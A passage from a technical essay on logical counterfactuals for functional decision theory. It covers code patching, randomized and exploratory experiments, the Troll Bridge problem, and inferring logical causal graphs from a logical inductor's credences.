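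Another suggested remedy is for the agent to stay slightly unsure of what it will do, since no machine is perfectly reliable. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this often fails. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can find the same spurious proof for the case it considers 95% likely. Hardware failure may also be the only way the agent can picture itself acting differently, which brings back the problem of the cosmic ray and the hospital bill.

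### Reasoning about impossible worlds

Logicians can suppose something impossible without making every statement follow from it. On a common account, "if X were the case, Y would be" is true when Y holds in those worlds that are most like ours among the worlds where X holds. No possible world has A outputting 0 on x, so every conditional that begins "if A output 0 on x" is true by default. Impossible-worlds semantics adds worlds in which logical falsehoods hold. With these worlds included, "if A output 0, C would output 0" can be false, because C still outputs 1 in the impossible worlds most like ours.

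Paraconsistent logics instead change the rules of inference so that a contradiction no longer proves everything. Many reject the move from steps 2 and 3 to step 4 in the proof above. An agent using such a logic might conclude that B outputs 0, because B has the same code as A, without being able to conclude anything new about C.

It is harder to say whether E depends on A. If the agent may reason backwards from "A does not output 1" to "the sum is not more than $1,000", she will conclude that E outputs 0 too. If her logic forbids that step, E stays at 1. The same problem arises with impossible worlds, where we have to ask whether a world in which only A, B and P output 0 is more like ours than one in which E also outputs 0. A theorist can settle this by choosing rules of inference or a measure of similarity, but she is then deciding what depends on A instead of discovering it.

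An experiment can prove the experimenter's causal graph wrong. When the police force a traffic jam, for example, the experimenter can observe whether the employee arrives late or on time and compare that with the graph's prediction. Even if conditionals about outputs a program cannot produce have correct answers, no experiment can find them, because no one can observe a world in which the program produces those outputs.

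### Patching the program

An experimenter can still change the code on A's machine. Suppose she replaces A's program with a single instruction to output 0 and runs everything on x again. This meets all four requirements, because the machine could have held different code, her edit changes no other mechanism, she can choose when to make it by tossing a coin, and the results are definite.

The patched machine outputs 0. B, which runs the original code on another machine, still outputs 1, and so do E and C. An experimenter who took this as a test of logical dependence would group B with E and C.

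In the twin prisoner's dilemma, this mistake would make defecting look better than cooperating. The patched agent defects while her twin still cooperates, so she gets 3 instead of 2. Soares and Fallenstein agree that someone who can reprogram one of the two agents after the copying should make it defect. But if an agent reads about the experiment and concludes that she should defect, her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

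The patch changes only what one machine runs, and the original program still outputs 1 on x wherever it runs. The patch therefore doesn't show what functional decision theorists need to know, which is what would happen if the function that A computes had a different output.

P's forecast depends on which code it reads. If P analyses the patched file, it forecasts 0, because the file has an ordinary causal influence on the forecast. If P made its forecast from a copy of the code taken last week, the forecast stays at 1.

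Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case in which this matters. A researcher obtains a copy of a wealthy AI agent's original code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost them both $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if the code shows that the agent would pay. After the researcher has copied the code, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse.

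If the original code leads the agent to rewrite itself, the researcher can predict this from the copy and will not release the virus. A technician could make the same change without the agent's involvement, but the researcher's copy would not show it, so the forecast would not change. The two edited files are identical, but the forecast depends on what the original code would decide, which the technician's edit does not test.

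Better analysis software would not help. Suppose the experimenter patches A's machine to output 0 or 1 at random and gives ENCO the data. B outputs 1 in every row, so an arrow from A to B cannot improve the predictions, and ENCO's penalty on arrows will remove it. ENCO might even miss P's causal response to the patched file, because it learns to make predictions from ordinary data, in which A never outputs 0.

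She could instead patch the master copy of the code before anyone copies or analyses it. But like the stored source code error described earlier, this would not affect a twin whose builders wrote the same algorithm independently.

Her remaining option is to patch every instance of A at once, but she must first decide which programs are instances or contain one. If she lists A, B and P, those three will output 0 while E and C output 1, which looks like the right answer. But if she lists A and E, those two will output 0, and the results will seem to support that grouping just as well. With four other programs there are 16 possible lists, and any program she adds will output 0 because she patched it.

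The experimenter could avoid guessing if she could reliably recognise A's algorithm inside other programs. Soares and Fallenstein note that something loosely similar is possible in some restricted settings. But an experimenter who could do this in general would know before patching anything that B and P contain A's algorithm.

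## Randomized experiments on one's own action

An agent who cannot change what her program outputs on x could still randomize her decisions. If a coin decides whether she cooperates, then over a long series of games she will sometimes cooperate and sometimes not, and she can compare the results. Medical researchers use the same kind of randomized experiment to find out what a drug does.

### Why random assignment works

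Suppose a researcher wants to know whether aspirin shortens headaches. Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the length of her headache if she takes aspirin, and Y(0), its length if she does not. The average causal effect is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the average over all patients. This effect is difficult to measure because, as Richardson, Schulz and Gopnik explain in *Data-Mining Probabilists or Experimental Determinists?*, we can usually observe only one of the two outcomes for any patient.

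Take a population with two kinds of headache:

| Headache | Share of patients | Length with aspirin | Length without aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Severe | 50% | 5 hours | 6 hours |

Suppose aspirin shortens every headache by an hour. If patients choose for themselves, those in more pain will take it more often, say 80% of people with severe headaches and 20% of people with mild ones. Headaches then last 4.2 hours on average among those who take aspirin and 2.8 hours among those who don't, so aspirin seems to make headaches longer. If the researcher instead tosses a coin to decide whether each patient takes aspirin, half the headaches in each group are severe. The averages are then 3 hours with aspirin and 4 without, and the difference is the true effect.

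The coin works because it is independent of the potential outcomes. Let T be 1 for patients who take aspirin and 0 for the others, and let Y be the length that the researcher observes. Then

E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = E[Y(1) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

The first step holds because the researcher sees Y(1) in patients who took aspirin and Y(0) in the rest. The second step requires the coin flip to be independent of how a patient would respond, so that the treated patients have the same average Y(1) as the untreated patients.

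Richardson and colleagues make the same point with causal graphs. If treatment and outcome are dependent, then the treatment affects the outcome, the outcome affects the treatment, or the two have a common cause, such as a doctor's beliefs about the patient. When a coin flip determines who gets the drug, the only remaining explanation is that the treatment affects the outcome.

The result of a randomized experiment is an average, which can hide effects on individuals. Richardson and colleagues imagine a treatment that switches every patient's gender. Everyone in the treated group changes, but if the group began with equal numbers of men and women, the proportions stay the same.

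A decision-maker also needs a reason to apply the result to herself, which *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2021) calls exchangeability. She must consider the patients similar enough to her that, if she took the aspirin, her headache would be just like another headache in the treated group.

In the aspirin trial, the coin decides who takes aspirin, so the severity of the headache no longer influences it. The researcher wants to remove that influence because it distorts her comparison. An agent's decision function normally determines the agent's action, and a functional decision theorist wants to know what else depends on that function. If a coin determines the action instead, the experiment removes the link the theorist is looking for.

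### Twins who toss coins

Suppose the two agents in the twin prisoner's dilemma each toss a fair coin, and each cooperates on heads and defects on tails. Four combinations are equally likely:

| | Twin's coin: heads | Twin's coin: tails | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating on average. It also yields 1 more in every round, since the twin's coin has already determined the twin's move. The experiment is sound and correctly shows that the agent gains by defecting if she alone changes her move.

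But her twin will draw the same conclusion. If both defect from then on, each gets 1 per round, less than the 1.5 they averaged while tossing coins.

A second design seems to fix this by giving both twins the same seed, the starting number from which programs often generate their random choices. If both twins cooperate when the seed is even and defect when it is odd, they always make the same move. Each twin then gets 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, as a functional decision theorist expects.

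This time, the assignment is not independent of the potential outcomes. When the seed is even, the twin cooperates, so the agent would get 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. When it is odd, the twin defects, so she would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. She cooperates only when the seed is even, which is when both of her potential outcomes are high. The seed is an ordinary common cause of the two moves, as the lesion is of smoking and cancer, so the formula above no longer applies.

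With a shared seed, an unrelated program could produce the same averages as an exact copy of the agent, because any program that outputs 1 on even seeds will match her in every round. Comparing rounds can only show the effect of the seed, since nothing else varies. The copy arguably has a better reason for matching her, because it runs the same program she does, but the comparison can't detect this when that program is the same in every round. Whether cooperating looks better therefore depends on whether the experimenter uses separate coins or a shared seed.

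### Learning by exploring

An agent can randomize only some of the time. Demski and Garrabrant discuss epsilon-exploration, in which an agent normally takes the action it considers best but takes each of the others with a small probability ε.

Exploration is meant to help agents that are certain of their own actions. If an agent is certain it will not take the $10 bill, it cannot use ordinary conditional probability to work out what taking it would bring. The formula divides the probability of "I take the $10 and get $10" by the probability of "I take the $10", and both are zero. An agent that explores sometimes takes the $10, so the probability of taking it is never zero. When it does, it sees that it has $10 and learns to prefer that action. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent can learn realistic expectations this way if it plays similar games often enough and its hypotheses include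 something close to the truth.

The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem would arguably return. The agent could also treat its exploration rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds. One proposed rule avoids both problems by having the agent do something else whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

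Exploration is risky for an agent that faces many decisions, because a single bad choice may be disastrous in some of them. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a post about agents that use logical inductors (algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved), raises this problem but treats another as more serious. An agent that explores can take an action either because it expects a good outcome or because it is exploring, and other agents may be able to foresee the action only when the agent takes it for the first reason.

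Suppose an agent plays many rounds of Newcomb's problem and does the opposite of its default action in a random 1% of them. The predictor knows the default but cannot foresee when the agent will deviate from it, so she fills the opaque box if and only if the default is to one-box.

| Agent's default | Opaque box | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 (when exploring) |
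| Two-box | empty | $0 (when exploring) | $1,000 |

Two-boxing looks $1,000 better whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes by default. An agent that starts by one-boxing will notice that its rare two-boxing rounds pay more, and will switch. The predictor then leaves the box empty, and the agent's income falls from about $1,000,000 a round to about $1,000. When the agent then explores by one-boxing, it gets nothing, which seems to confirm that it was right to switch. *logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* gives the same figures for an agent that begins by one-boxing, and *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* finds the same outcome in a version with $5 and $10 bills, where the agent would earn a large reward if the predictor expected it to take the $5.

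Dawid's distinction between intended and applied treatments in medical trials explains the result. Dawid uses a separate variable for each because a patient selected for aspirin may be prevented from taking it. The agent's default is like the intended treatment, and its exploratory action is like the applied one. Exploration changes the applied action but not the default, and the predictor responds only to the default.

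The agent could also compare its whole record before and after the switch. Suppose it has played 10,000 rounds with each default. Over all 20,000 rounds, one-boxing has paid $990,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000. These are the values that evidential and functional decision theory assign to the two choices when the predictor is 99% accurate.

A statistician would reject this comparison because the default is a common cause of the agent's action and the box's contents. The standard remedy is to compare rounds that share a default, just as one would compare patients with equally severe headaches. That brings back the $1,000 advantage for two-boxing. A functional decision theorist would object that the dependence lies in the default, so the remedy removes it. But she can't simply trust the pooled averages either, because they would be identical if the predictor had been looking at something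 else all along and had happened to stop filling the box when the agent changed its default.

The failure occurs with more than one learning rule. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied reinforcement learning algorithms that estimate the value of each action from the rewards it has brought, in environments like Newcomb's problem. They proved that such an algorithm can settle on a policy only if every action the policy chooses is the best available given that policy. One-boxing doesn't meet this condition, because if the predictor expects it, the opaque box is full and taking both boxes would bring $1,000 more.

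Exploration also undermines cooperation. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. Suppose both begin by cooperating. The opponent can't foresee a random defection, so the agent gets 3 instead of 2 in those rounds (with the payoffs above) and learns to defect. Over time the opponent learns to expect defection and defects too. The agent sees the opponent defecting more often, but in its data this is unrelated to its own action in any particular round.

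Demski and Garrabrant give a more everyday example, in which someone applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If the applicant explores by stealing once at random, the interviewer may be unable to foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off oddity, so stealing turns out well. An applicant with a policy of stealing would not get the job. Exploration shows the consequences of taking an action unpredictably, which can be very different from the consequences of taking it as a policy.

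### Installing a program at random

The obvious response is to randomize the default itself. Suppose an outsider tosses a coin to decide whether to install a program that always one-boxes or one that always two-boxes, and the predictor then reads the agent's installed program. Agents with the one-boxing program receive $1,000,000 and agents with the two-boxing program receive $1,000, a difference of $999,000 in favour of one-boxing.

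This is a proper randomized experiment, and its results agree with functional decision theory. It also gives the right answer when the predictor looks only at eye colour. Installing a program doesn't change anyone's eye colour, so the two-boxing program earns $1,000 more in that case.

The experiment, however, measures the causal effect of installing a program before the forecast. A causal decision theorist can accept all of its results. She would have the one-boxing program installed in herself beforehand if she could, but otherwise she will still take both boxes. The experiment also misses dependence that does not run through the installed file. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, installing a new program on one machine leaves the twin's machine unchanged, as the code patch in the previous section did.

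An agent who is already standing in front of the boxes cannot run this experiment on herself. The predictor has already examined her program, so replacing it now would not affect the forecast. Even if she had replaced it in time, her original program would have made that decision, and a good predictor would have taken it into account. In Dawid's terms, she is not exchangeable with the people in the experiment, because a coin flip determined their programs, but not hers, before the predictor looked.

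Demski and Garrabrant point out that a theorist who writes down a decision problem can try different agents in it and easily say which does best. But the theorist has already divided the world into an agent and an environment with an agent-shaped hole, "which is most of the work". An agent inside the problem can't observe how the environment would respond if a different agent filled the hole.

### Troll Bridge

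In the experiments so far, exploration gives misleading results about other agents. An agent that reasons about its own exploration can run into another problem, even after thousands of good results.

The post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying behind is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier mathematical version without the troll. In that version, one action is worth 10 if a standard theory of arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, and the alternative is worth 5.

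In the first version in *Troll Bridge*, the bad reason for crossing is unsound logic, so the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent. In a later version, for an agent that works with probabilities, the bad reason is the chicken rule, which in its simplest form requires an agent to take any action it has proved it will not take. Designers add this rule to block spurious proofs, since an agent with a consistent logic can then never prove that it will avoid an action.

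The post connects this rule step by step to random exploration. An agent could take any action to which it gives a probability of zero, or any action whose probability is below some small ε, or it could take each action at random with probability ε. All these rules stop an agent from becoming certain that it will avoid an action, and they make it act for a reason other than the expected payoff. The troll matched to an exploring agent therefore blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as exploration or if its logic is inconsistent.

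The exploring agent plays the game repeatedly and learns from it. Now and then it explores, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. The rest of the time it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, with the chicken rule as a safeguard, and it is certain of anything it has proved. Let S be the statement "if I cross this time, I get −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that S is provable, and that I cross anyway.
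2. I can also prove that staying behind pays 0. So I am not crossing because crossing looked better.
3. Then either I am exploring, or I am crossing because of the chicken rule, which would mean that my logic is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, and I get −10. So if S is provable, S is true.

Because the agent can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S by Löb's theorem, which also produced the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. From then on, the agent crosses only when it explores, and the troll blows up the bridge each time.

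Yet if the agent had ignored the proof and crossed because it expected to gain, the troll would have let it pass. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent built on a logical inductor may cross this way for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, until it notices the proof and stops for good. In the post's version without random exploration, the agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, because it is certain of the explosion and so never weighs the risk.

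The agent may not be reasoning badly. One reader replied to the post that an agent which acts only on proofs would have to prove itself consistent before crossing, which a consistent agent can't do, so it is right to expect trouble if it crosses. *Troll Bridge* concedes that such an agent has good grounds for not crossing, but holds that an agent which works with probabilities should be able to accept a small risk. It compares the mistake to misjudging a chess move. A player should first work out where the move leads, without assuming that only a fool would play it. Otherwise she may avoid a good move that looks foolish only because she avoids it.

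The trap requires an agent that reasons about proofs. An agent that learns only from rewards can also fail to cross if the troll punishes its exploration, but it will cross if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers the problem unfair if the troll only punishes exploration. The post suggests that in the real Troll Bridge, no starting beliefs should be enough to get the agent across.

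In the unfair version, an agent that records its random crossings separately finds that they average −10, while its deliberate crossings average 10. The randomized figure is accurate, but the agent should not use it to decide whether to cross deliberately. Dropping exploration and the chicken rule would not solve the problem, because spurious proofs would then return, and *Troll Bridge* says these are much more common than trolls.

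### Whether the randomizing agent is the same agent

Program A from the running example outputs 1 on x every time. Suppose its designer adds a coin toss that reverses A's output in 1% of rounds. The result is a different program with two inputs, x and the coin toss. An output of 0 shows what the new program does after a certain toss, but A's output on x is still 1. Other agents may also treat the new program differently. For instance, a predictor could leave the box empty for anyone who randomizes. Experiments with the new program can be used to learn about A only if the rest of the world responds to both programs in the same way, and the agent would need to know that in advance.

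A defender of exploration can reply that the agent doesn't need a real coin. It can make pseudorandom choices, which come from a fixed calculation whose results look random, such as the distant digits of pi. These choices only have to be unpredictable to the part of the agent that learns. The agent is then an ordinary deterministic program, and if it has had this exploration rule from the start, its experiments test its actual program.

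The reply removes one objection, but what the agent learns now depends on whether the predictor can calculate the digits. A predictor who cannot calculate them can forecast only the default action, so the agent learns to two-box, as before. A predictor with much more computing power can calculate exactly when the agent will explore. Her forecast then matches the explored actions as well, so one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, and the agent learns to one-box. In this case exploration detects a dependence beyond ordinary causation, since the agent and the predictor may calculate the digits separately, on machines that have never been in contact.

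Exploration would also succeed against an exact copy. If the copy uses the same digits in the same rounds, the two explore together, and the agent finds that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. But the digits play the same role here as the shared seed did, since an unrelated program that happened to use the same digits would match the agent equally well.

*Predictable Exploration* considers making the digits so easy to calculate that every predictor can foresee the exploration. But then the learner can foresee it too. It knows which action it is about to take, so its expectations about the other action again have no basis.

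Pseudorandom exploration also leaves the agent's output in each round fixed, just as A's output on x is fixed. If the digits make the agent two-box in round 500, it could not have one-boxed in that round. The action looks random only to a learner that has not yet calculated the digit.

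## Using an agent's uncertainty about logical facts as data

A learner that has not calculated a digit of pi can still assign a probability to each possible value. Similarly, an agent who has A's source code but has not run it on x may have a credence (subjective probability) of 0.5 that A outputs 1, even though the output is fixed. She also has credences about combinations, such as "A and B both output 1". Together, these credences form a joint distribution over facts that never vary. An independence test only needs a joint distribution, so perhaps she can test her own credences instead of a table of runs.

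### Uncertainty that calculation can remove

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows what algorithm it runs may be unsure of the output because she does not know the input, which could depend on a coin toss she did not see. She may also know the input and still be unsure of the output because she has not worked it out. For example, the algorithm might check whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. Her uncertainty about the digit is called logical uncertainty, and she can resolve it by calculating, without the new observation she would need to learn how the coin landed.

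Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logical facts. It requires any statement to be at least as probable as a statement that implies it. In classical logic, "1 + 1 = 2" implies every other truth of arithmetic, including the truth about that digit, so a reasoner who obeyed the theory would be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. She would also be certain of A's output from the start, so her credences would give the same zeros as a table full of 1s. The substitute therefore needs an account of which credences are sensible for someone who has not finished reasoning.

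### How a logical inductor sets its credences

Logical inductors provide one such account. Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices on a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the inductor publishes prices, and a price of 50 cents means a credence of 0.5. A separate process releases theorems. By day n, for instance, it may have released every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

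Traders are programs that buy and sell at the published prices. On day n, each trader sees n and all the prices so far, and must produce its orders in time polynomial in n (such as n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ). A trader's holdings have a value for each way of marking statements true or false that the theorems released so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit.

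Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks a limited sum until the proof appears. After that, each new share earns a guaranteed profit of 50 cents, so the trader exploits the market. A market is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind can exploit it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a market exists by constructing one. Each day, their algorithm looks for prices at which a combined trader, made up of a growing number of individual traders, would not buy or sell anything. If a trader bought the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every other price, there would be no price at which that trader did not trade. The rules therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price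 in between.

Two of the resulting theorems apply to the running example. Because B copies A, the sentence "A and B give different outputs on problem n" is false for every problem n in a long numbered list of decision problems. These sentences are quick to write down even if the programs take years to run. *Logical Induction* proves that for sentences like these, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches zero. The inductor therefore comes to assign a high probability to B matching A long before it could run either program.

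If P matches A on 90% of the problems, and no efficient method can pick out the exceptions, then by another theorem the price of "P matches A on problem n" approaches 90 cents. For the same reason, if distant digits of pi are as hard to predict as they seem, an inductor's credence that one of them is a 7 approaches 10%.

These guarantees concern the long run, with no limit on how long they may take to hold. On a given day the prices may not form a probability distribution. *Logical Induction* describes an inductor that on day 17 prices a statement at 0.01 and the conjunction of that statement with another at 0.12. The conditional probability would be 12, so the paper's definition caps it at 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

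### The five programs again

Suppose an agent has reached sensible credences about the five programs by some such method. Her credence that A outputs 1 on x is 0.5. Whichever output A gives, she is certain that B matches it and 90% sure that P does. She has not counted the characters in x, so she thinks C is as likely to differ from A as to match it.

E outputs 1 exactly when the sum of money in x is large. Suppose x gives the sum as a long formula that the agent has not evaluated, so she is 50% sure the sum is large. She knows A's reasoning takes the sum into account, among other things, and thinks A outputs 1 with probability 0.8 if the sum is large and 0.2 if it is not. She therefore assigns probability 0.8 to E and A giving the same output.

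With these credences, a program that matches A with probability m has a mutual information with A of

1 + m log m + (1 − m) log (1 − m),

with logarithms to base 2. For P this gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The table also shows what remains once she takes the size of the sum as given, and what remains once she has run A.

| Program | Credence that it matches A | Mutual information with A | Given the size of the sum | After running A |
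|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0 |
| P | 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 0.36 bits | 0 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.28 bits | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the agent runs A, the tests give the grouping that a functional decision theorist wants. C is independent of A. E depends on A at first but is independent of it given the size of the sum, just as the employee's lateness was independent of football matches given traffic jams. B and P remain dependent on A. If the agent draws an arrow from A to P and sets A's output to 1, the opaque box is full with probability 0.9, so one-boxing is worth $900,000. If she sets the output to 0, two-boxing is worth $101,000. If she draws an arrow from A to B, she cooperates with her twin.

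She had to think of including the size of the sum as a variable to get this result. Without it, E looks like a less accurate version of P. The result also requires A's output to depend on something besides the sum. If the sum fully determined that output, conditioning on the sum would remove the link to B as well. Exact relations between variables cause this kind of problem more generally.

When she runs A and sees a 1, the last column applies and every link disappears. She might still hope to use a logical inductor to find what B would output if A output 0. While "A outputs 0" costs 50 cents, ordinary conditional probability implies that B outputs 0 too. Once the price is zero, the formula fails, as it did for the agent that was certain not to take the $10 bill. *Logical Induction* defines the conditional credence of every statement as 1 in this case, so "B outputs 0" and "B outputs 1" both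 get 1, much as both would follow from a contradiction by the principle of explosion.

The paper also proves that conditioning an inductor on a statement gives an inductor for the theory with that statement added as an axiom. If the axiom is "A outputs 0", the enlarged theory is contradictory. Its theorems eventually rule out every assignment of true and false to statements, so no assignment is left under which a trader could make unlimited gains. Any prices would then satisfy the definition, so the theorem doesn't restrict the answer.

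Mathematicians often do better than this. They may say, when asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, that there would be elliptic curves of a kind now known not to exist. *Logical Induction* lists giving sensible answers to counterpossible questions among the desirable properties of a reasoner, but describes its own algorithm's success at this as "interesting but unclear".

### Forgetting and rewinding

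*Operationalizing FDT*, which was online by March 2026, proposes to define logical causal graphs by conditional independence in an agent's credences. The recipe described earlier, in which the agent guesses a graph and then checks it, uses her present credences as long as they are all far from 0 and 1. If some are not, she knows too much. The post then suggests that she forget the values in question, or rewind to a time when she did not know them. With a logical inductor she could look up the prices from an earlier day. (The post also offers a measure based on proofs, which is meant to work even for facts she already knows.)

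The post also uses forgetting to evaluate decisions, as in Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds an agent stranded in the desert and takes her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive. The rescue is worth 1,000 to her and paying costs 1. Once in town, she knows she has been rescued, and if she holds that fact fixed, paying only loses her 1. But in the logical graph, an arrow leads from "my algorithm pays" to the rescue. Under the post's rule, she forgets everything downstream of her decision, including that she is in town, then cuts the arrows into the decision and sets its value. Paying is now worth 999 and refusing is worth 0, so she pays.

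In ordinary causal graphs this step makes no difference, because nobody has yet observed the effects of a present act. The post expresses less confidence about cutting the incoming arrows. An agent who only forgets and then conditions on her decision also pays, and her theory is closer to evidential decision theory.

To carry out either version, she has to forget a logical fact without forgetting how it relates to others. The post raises this problem but gives no specific method for solving it. It suggests that makeshift methods may exist, such as erasing particular arguments from memory.

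The difficulty arises even with two programs. Suppose the agent has run both A and B, then deletes A's output from memory. If she still remembers that B outputs 1 and that B copies A, she can deduce A's output, so she must forget B's output too. If she remembers that P forecast 1, her credence that A outputs 1 rises only to 0.9, and the mutual information between A and B is 0.47 bits instead of 1. She needs to forget whatever reveals A's output and keep whatever shows how other programs relate to it. But to sort her knowledge this way, she must already know which programs are related to A, which is what she wanted to learn from the graph.

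Rewinding avoids the sorting, since she takes back an entire earlier state of mind. Its success depends on the order in which she learned things:

| What the agent knows at the time | Credence that A outputs 1 | Credence that B matches A | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing about how B works | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B runs A's code | 0.5 | 1 | 1 bit |
| B runs A's code, and nearly all of A's calculation | 0.99 | 1 | 0.08 bits |
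| B runs A's code, and A's output | 1 | 1 | 0 |

She should return to the state in the second row, where she knows that B copies A but not what A outputs. But she may never have been in that state. If A is a short program, she may have run it before she looked at B's code.

A logical inductor adds another difficulty, because its guarantees do not cover any particular day. *Logical Induction* points out that a market would still be a logical inductor if someone set all its prices on day 23 to zero. An agent who rewound to that day would find nothing useful. Rewinding is most promising when x comes late in a long series of similar problems, because the inductor may by then have learned how the programs relate without being able to run them on x.

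The agent also has to decide which proofs to undo. In a case the post calls logical XOR blackmail, she finds a proof that either she will die soon or she will set fire to $10, but not both. The two are now perfectly dependent in her credences, and burning the money would be excellent news. By stipulation, though, burning it is not upstream of her death. The proof links the two the way a traffic jam linked matches and roadworks.

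Rewinding to before she found the proof removes the misleading link, but rewinding to before she proved that B runs A's code also removes a link she needs. Her credences alone do not distinguish the two proofs. The post questions whether an agent could ever find the first proof unless burning the money and dying were logically connected. If it could not, the example would be less troubling, but this is a guess about which proofs exist.

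Drawing the line between thinking and observing is also difficult. Under the post's proposal, an agent never updates on observations, which prevents her from counting the same evidence twice when she has copies. She may still update to some extent on logical arguments, so it matters whether she multiplied two numbers in her head or read the product off a calculator. The post calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly" but offers no better one.

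### Which way the arrows point

Mutual information is symmetric, so 0.53 bits between A and P is equally compatible with an arrow from A to P and an arrow from P to A. An agent needs to know the direction. If the arrow runs from P to A, cutting the arrows into A and setting its output leaves the forecast unchanged, so the agent will take both boxes.

*Operationalizing FDT* calls this the biggest obstacle to its definition. It replies that real causal graphs are very rich, so if X does not cause Y, some dependence among the many surrounding variables will probably show it.

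For example, suppose that the predictor P copies A's output unless it has a bug that makes it output 0 whatever it reads. The agent's credence in the bug is 0.2, and learning A's output alone would not change it. But suppose she first learns that P output 0. If she then learns that A outputs 1, she can conclude that P has the bug. If she learns that A outputs 0, her credence in the bug is 0.2. So A and the bug are independent, but they become dependent given P's output. This is the pattern of a collider, and the PC algorithm would draw arrows from both A and the bug to P.

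This works because something other than A also influences P. Nothing comparable exists for B, an exact copy that the agent trusts completely, because whatever bears on B's output bears equally on A's. The agent could treat A and B as a single variable, as functional decision theorists do when they set the function that both programs compute. But her credences fit an arrow in either direction, so this choice comes from the theory.

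The post's second, more radical reply is that it needs only the rules of conditional independence from the idea of causation. That suits the version of its theory in which the agent does not cut incoming arrows, because conditioning on A's output changes her credence about B whichever way the arrow points. Even in that version, she is supposed to forget the facts downstream of her decision, and she needs the arrows' directions to identify them.

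### Credences are not samples

In a table of data, each row is a separate observation, and errors tend to cancel out as the number of rows grows. An agent's credences don't come from rows, so this doesn't happen. Suppose that a slip in her reasoning gives her a credence of 0.6 that C matches A. Consulting that credence 10,000 times would return 0.6 each time, and the mutual information would be 0.03 bits instead of 0. With real data, a G test could show whether such a small figure was due to chance, but the test requires a number of rows, and here there is none. If she treats every figure above zero as a dependence, C gets an arrow. She could ignore small figures instead, but the method doesn't provide a cut-off.

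A logical inductor has some protection against persistent error. *Logical Induction* proves that over a long series of statements that can be proved or disproved, the average gap between the inductor's prices and the truth keeps returning to zero. But errors in opposite directions on different problems can cancel in that average, so a small average gap doesn't ensure that the prices are accurate for the agent's decision about x.

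The graph also varies from one reasoner to another. Two agents might read the same source code and both be 50% sure that A outputs 1. One has noticed that B is A with its variables renamed, and finds 1 bit of mutual information between the outputs of A and B. The other thinks B is an unrelated program and finds none. Both have applied the method correctly, but the second agent will defect against B even if B is her twin.

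A defender can correctly reply that every agent has to act on the credences she has, and that a scientist with poor data will also draw a poor causal graph. But the scientist can collect more data, and her variables will keep varying as she does. The second agent has to study the programs for longer, and if she discovers what A outputs before she discovers that B copies it, her credences will still show no dependence between them.

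## Causal discovery when variables determine one another

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) recalls that one of the first ideas researchers had after discovering logical inductors was to apply Pearl's methods to a logical inductor's probabilities to infer what he calls logical causality. By 2021 he thought this approach had been "doomed to fail" because many of the variables are exact functions of one another.

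Causal discovery works best when each variable has some noise of its own, and a variable fully determined by another has none. For example, if B copies A, then A's output determines B's. Similarly, if x is a sum of money, x determines whether the sum is more than $1,000. This problem arises even when all of an agent's credences are far from 0 and 1, so it is separate from the problem that arises when she already knows an output.

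### An independence the graph does not imply

Suppose the agent has not yet evaluated the formula for the sum of money in x. She thinks the sum, S, is equally likely to be $100, $500, $1,000,000 or $2,000,000. Let L be 1 if S is $1,000,000 or $2,000,000, and 0 otherwise. As before, she thinks A outputs 1 with probability 0.8 if L is 1 and 0.2 if L is 0. Given L, the exact amount makes no difference to A's output. The natural graph is S → L → A.

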